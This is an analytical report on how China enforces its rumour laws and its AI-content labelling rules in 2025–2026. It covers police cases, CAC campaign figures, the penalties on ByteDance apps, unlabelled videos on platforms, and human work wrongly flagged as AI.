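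The police role may grow. In January 2026 the ministry published a draft law on cybercrime, which the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) described as shifting control of the internet from the CAC to the police. In July the ministry said it was still working to get the law passed.

### Why the published cases cannot settle the dispute

None of the ten case descriptions in the November list involves criticism of the Party or its leaders. This is weaker evidence for the protective view than a random sample would be, because the ministry chose the ten from a year in which police had handled more than 170 cases by the end of June. It has more reason to publicise a case about a fake bridge collapse than the detention of someone whose post turned out to be true.

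Outsiders cannot easily check the rest. The lists mask most names, and Article 136 of the revised law requires the police to seal records of such offences, with exceptions for official investigations and authorised searches. Sealing may help people who once posted something foolish find jobs, but it also prevents researchers from counting how many rumour cases concerned officials, companies or disasters. The lists can prove that police punish harmful fakes, but not how often they punish anything else or whether the penalties reduce the number of fakes.

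### A cloned voice, a fake flood and a rewritten novel

The cloned-voice fraud is an easy case for the protective view. The grandson can confirm that he never called, the bank can trace the money, and the victims want the police to act. The case doesn't depend on trusting the government's account of a public event. Critics of speech control can support the prosecution without changing their position, and any doubts they had would be about whether police can reach a leader who lives abroad.

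Fake disaster videos are harder to judge. Thousands of visitors can see whether the glass bridge is standing, so punishing a man who knowingly faked its collapse is easy to defend. The same powers are more dangerous when only officials have access to the scene, or when a fake illustrates a real complaint. The courier in the typhoon clips was apparently invented, but couriers might well have to work in dangerous weather, and a viewer could share the clip to make that point. The word "deliberately" in Article 29 should protect that viewer, as well as someone who honestly but wrongly suspects that a company's video is AI-made. How much protection it gives depends on how the police judge a person's state of mind, and the published summaries rarely include the evidence for those judgments.

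The AI rewrite of a classic novel fits the critics' view best. OCPL attributes the labelling rules to a fear that synthetic content would pass for real and deceive the public, but few people would mistake a lurid new version of *Journey to the West* for the original. It also causes no financial loss or panic. If the video is obscene or aimed at children, the authorities can use the rules on obscenity and minors. Otherwise, they are enforcing an official judgement about taste and respect for national culture. The penalty is milder, though, since the CAC's examples involve action against accounts, and none of the ten police cases in November concerned a rewritten classic.

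## How strictly the AI rules are enforced

Writers who follow the subject disagree on how strict the CAC is about missing filings and labels, though few people doubt that China's censors can remove a political post quickly.

Publications for businesses describe enforcement as real and growing. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) tells foreign investors that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) had already reported in May that the CAC was enforcing the labelling rules more widely. Both serve readers who worry about compliance, so they have some reason to stress the risk.

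ChinaTalk argued in February 2026 that China had ambitious labelling rules but enforced them poorly, partly because Beijing wants the AI video industry to grow and partly because no platform wants to be stricter than its competitors.

About four months later, OCPL offered a third explanation, that the CAC does not expect full compliance but tries to keep violations within a tolerable range, and repeats its campaigns to remind companies that it is watching.

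### Labelling drives since November 2025

Much of the enforcement took place outside the two AI campaigns. On 25 November 2025, less than three months after the Labelling Measures took effect, the CAC announced action against a group of apps with missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that officials summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down.

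In February 2026 the CAC reported that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content. According to TechNode, the violations included fabricated stories, invented incidents and impersonation of public figures. Many of these users had probably deceived people as well as omitting a label, so the totals are weak evidence of how the CAC treats someone who posts a harmless AI landscape without one.

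A larger number appeared around 2 May. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the authorities removed over 98,000 accounts. However, an AI system wrote the summary, and the CAC does not seem to have published a notice with that figure. It could be a running total that includes the February accounts, so adding the two figures could count those accounts twice.

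The CAC also ran a campaign on short videos, starting with a trial on 12 platforms. Between January and mid-May 2026, platforms removed more than 520,000 videos, many of them staged scenes passed off as real, and punished over 68,000 accounts, China Daily reported. The CAC then extended the scheme nationwide. Platforms must now offer six labels, including one for AI-generated material and one for fiction, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Users must label a video before they can publish it, and platforms must also review their older videos in batches.

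On 10 July the CAC reported the first results of the national scheme in a notice reprinted by the technology site TMTPost. In nearly two months, platforms had removed 241,000 videos, taken action against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. Platforms corrected or added more than five labels for every video they removed, so the rule appears to be enforced routinely and not only against the worst offenders.

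The 1.275 million corrections are good evidence that the CAC can make platforms label videos, but they may include few AI videos. All the example cases in the notice are acted scenes, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child or a Bentley driver rescuing newlyweds on a motorway, and the notice does not mention AI in any of them.

### The action against ByteDance

On 28 April 2026, two days before the second AI campaign began, the CAC said it had found labelling failures in three products from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. They were the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the AI character app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina abroad). The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 rules on generative AI and the Labelling Measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

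Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel", according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). This is some evidence against the view that Beijing protects the companies behind its AI video boom, because ByteDance makes Seedance, one of the two video models whose success prompted ChinaTalk's February article.

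Reuters noted, though, that the CAC gave no details of the punishment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "responsible personnel" were fined, fired or reprimanded. The reported measures did not include removal from app stores, which the CAC had used against other apps in November. ByteDance may have corrected the problems faster than those developers did, or the CAC may have hesitated to remove a very popular video editor.

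The Labelling Measures set no fines, so any fine must come from another law. A harsher version of the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the National People's Congress' amended *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure can face fines of 500,000 to 10 million yuan (about US$70,000 to US$1.4 million) for security failures with serious consequences. China Daily reported that the individuals directly responsible can face fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the infrastructure loses its main functions.

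A video editor is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The more relevant change for platforms is a rise in fines for failing to remove illegal content, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes in *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). These fines may not cover a missing label, because an unlabelled AI clip of a sunset contains nothing illegal. They would more easily apply to a fake disaster video.

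The CAC does not seem to have published a fine against any AI company for missing labels. Market regulators have been more open about their fines for misleading AI advertisements. If the CAC fined ByteDance privately, the amount may have influenced ByteDance, but it could hardly have deterred competitors who never learned of it.

### Unlabelled videos on the platforms

Both ChinaTalk and OCPL looked for unlabelled AI videos and found them easily. In February, ChinaTalk's writer saw many clips of ancient towns and distorted versions of real places, none of them labelled. In early June, more than a month into the second AI campaign, OCPL's researcher still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu (RedNote abroad) and WeChat's video channels.

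The checks were informal, and neither researcher drew a random sample or counted how many AI videos carried labels. Platforms also choose videos to suit each user, so a researcher who keeps watching AI clips will probably see more of them. The checks show that unlabelled videos remained on major platforms during enforcement drives, but not what share of AI videos the platforms missed.

Some of the failures have technical causes. Labels are easily lost or removed as files pass between apps and users. ChinaTalk notes that clips from foreign video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular in China, but these generators don't have to include the metadata that Chinese platforms read. Clips that mix real and generated footage are even harder to detect. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had altered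 part of a real one. ChinaTalk's writer noticed many such videos, with real hills and buildings under artificial clouds.

A strict regulator would face these problems too, so unlabelled videos alone do not prove that Beijing is reluctant to act. ChinaTalk's argument that it is reluctant relies more on Beijing's motives. AI video is part of a national strategy to use AI across the economy, state media praise its commercial potential, and the state broadcaster has used it to make an animated series. Chinese companies also want users abroad, who might choose other countries' tools if China's were too restrictive.

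Micro-dramas, short series that people watch on their phones, have more than 800 million viewers in China, and the market exceeded 100 billion yuan (about US$15 billion) in 2025. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui, 2026) reports that AI has sharply increased production, but the article is mainly about an official's promise to supervise the industry more closely. The government evidently wants both growth and control, and its wish for growth does not prove that officials told inspectors to ignore violations.

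Political dissent is rare on the same platforms, which is better evidence because it suggests that companies work harder on what the Party cares about most. Part of the gap may exist because a platform can search for a leader's face or a banned phrase more easily than it can tell whether a video of a waterfall is AI-generated.

The Labelling Measures do not forbid companies from charging for copies without a visible label. ByteDance's Jimeng puts watermarks on free users' output but lets paying users avoid them, OCPL found. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, explains the legal requirements to users who want copies without a visible label. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN). The CAC penalised Jimeng in April, but the published accounts do not show whether the regulator objected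 to the paid option.

Perfect labelling would not stop every deception. In October 2026 Workers' Daily asked why "AI-generated" labels still fail to stop false information. It described videos of Xiaohai, an AI-generated character presented as a poor boy, who wept about his single-parent family and sold goods to sympathetic viewers. Some older people took a train to visit him.

### Removals compared with uploads

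ChinaTalk and OCPL both argue that the CAC removes very little compared with what people post. ChinaTalk compared February's 540,000 removals with the videos posted each day on TikTok (about 34 million) and Meta's platforms (100 million), but neither figure is for the Chinese internet. OCPL compared the 960,000 items from the first phase of the 2025 campaign with a better figure, the more than 130 million videos uploaded across China each day.

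The CAC's totals for the two phases of its 2026 campaign, as 香港中通社 reported them, add up to about 11.6 million items in 125 days, or some 93,000 a day. That is about one item for every 1,400 videos uploaded.

This ratio does not measure how strictly the rules are enforced. Most uploads are ordinary videos that break no rule, and many of the removed items were posts or advertisements rather than videos. The ratio also leaves out videos that platforms blocked before publication or allowed to stay up with a corrected label.

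The comparison is consistent with either strict or weak enforcement, because nobody has published a good enough estimate of how many uploads break the rules. If one upload in a thousand did, or 130,000 a day, and all the removed items were videos from that group, platforms would be catching more than 70% of them. If one in a hundred did, the same 93,000 removals would be about 7%.

### What Xiaohongshu removed by itself

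National totals also leave out much of what platforms do. According to OCPL, Xiaohongshu reported handling more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 AI-managed accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI. Its count of AI-managed accounts is more than ten times the roughly 75,000 accounts that the CAC reported for its whole national campaign over the next four months.

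The two counts cover different periods and probably different things. Software can register thousands of accounts at once, and a platform may delete them all without reporting them to the CAC as part of a campaign. But the gap is too large to treat the CAC's totals as a complete count of enforcement. They seem to include only the cases that platforms or local regulators assigned to a particular campaign.

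OCPL attributes Xiaohongshu's effort to its business, since users go there for advice from other people and would have less reason to stay if programs wrote the posts and replies. This complicates ChinaTalk's argument about competition, because a platform that competes on trust may remove more than the CAC demands, while one that earns money from traffic may prefer to leave AI content alone. Xiaohongshu's figures are self-reported, and a company that actively removes fake accounts can still be bad at labelling. OCPL's researcher found unlabelled videos there about a month after the period those figures cover.

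### Human work that platforms mistake for AI

Stricter detection can hurt people who make their own work. Zhang's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports that in September 2025, the month the Labelling Measures took effect, creators were already complaining that platforms had mistaken original paintings, articles and videos for AI output and removed them or shown them to fewer people. OCPL found similar complaints in 2026. Xiaohongshu and Weibo users who wrote posts to a popular template were given AI labels, and some digital artists began livestreaming as they drew to prove the work was theirs.

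One such dispute reached the Beijing Internet Court. The platform had hidden a short written answer by a user named Tang and muted him for a day because it took the text for undeclared AI content. His appeal to the platform failed, and he sued. CCTV reported in November 2026 that the company told the court both software and a human reviewer had identified the answer as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, saying the method was a trade secret.

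The judges accepted that the platform could check for AI content, but ruled that it needed a reasonable basis for punishing Tang. They thought it unrealistic to expect drafts of an answer written on the spot. The platform controlled the software and its results, so it had to explain its decision in terms a user could understand. It had not, so the court found it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The judges seem to have left open whether Tang wrote the text.

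The court received 311 lawsuits over platforms' penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to China National Radio. The plaintiffs include shopkeepers with frozen payments and livestreamers who lost their channels, so the increase doesn't measure AI mistakes. The figures also leave out most people whose posts disappear for a day, because they will never sue.

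With so many uploads, some mistakes are unavoidable. If nearly all of the 130 million daily uploads were human-made, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-made videos would make more than a million such mistakes a day. A platform could lower that number by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it would then miss more AI videos. This trade-off gives even a determined regulator a reason to tolerate some unlabelled content.

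### How much is tolerable?

OCPL's explanation fits both the series of drives from November 2025 to September 2026 and the light public penalty for ByteDance. But the CAC has never published a level of violations that it would accept, which makes the theory hard to disprove. OCPL could explain a fall in unlabelled videos as successful deterrence and a rise as greater tolerance.

Checking the same kinds of video before, during and after a campaign would help show which account is right. If OCPL is right, labelling should improve while the CAC is watching and then slip back. If enforcement is really tightening, as China Briefing believes, the improvement should last.

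The rules set no minimum detection rate, so the CAC would find it difficult to hold platforms to a target. The authorities have issued guidance on detection, but it is non-binding and OCPL describes it as vague.

The European Union has a similar gap. According to OCPL, the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act apply from August 2026. The accompanying code of practice discusses error rates and the risk of wrongly flagging human work, but gives no numerical limits. China's written rules are more demanding, since they set measurements for labels and place duties on app stores and users as well as AI companies. Even so, viewers in Shanghai may not see a larger share of AI videos with labels than viewers in Berlin. To find out, researchers would have to post the same AI clips on platforms in both places and count how many received a label.
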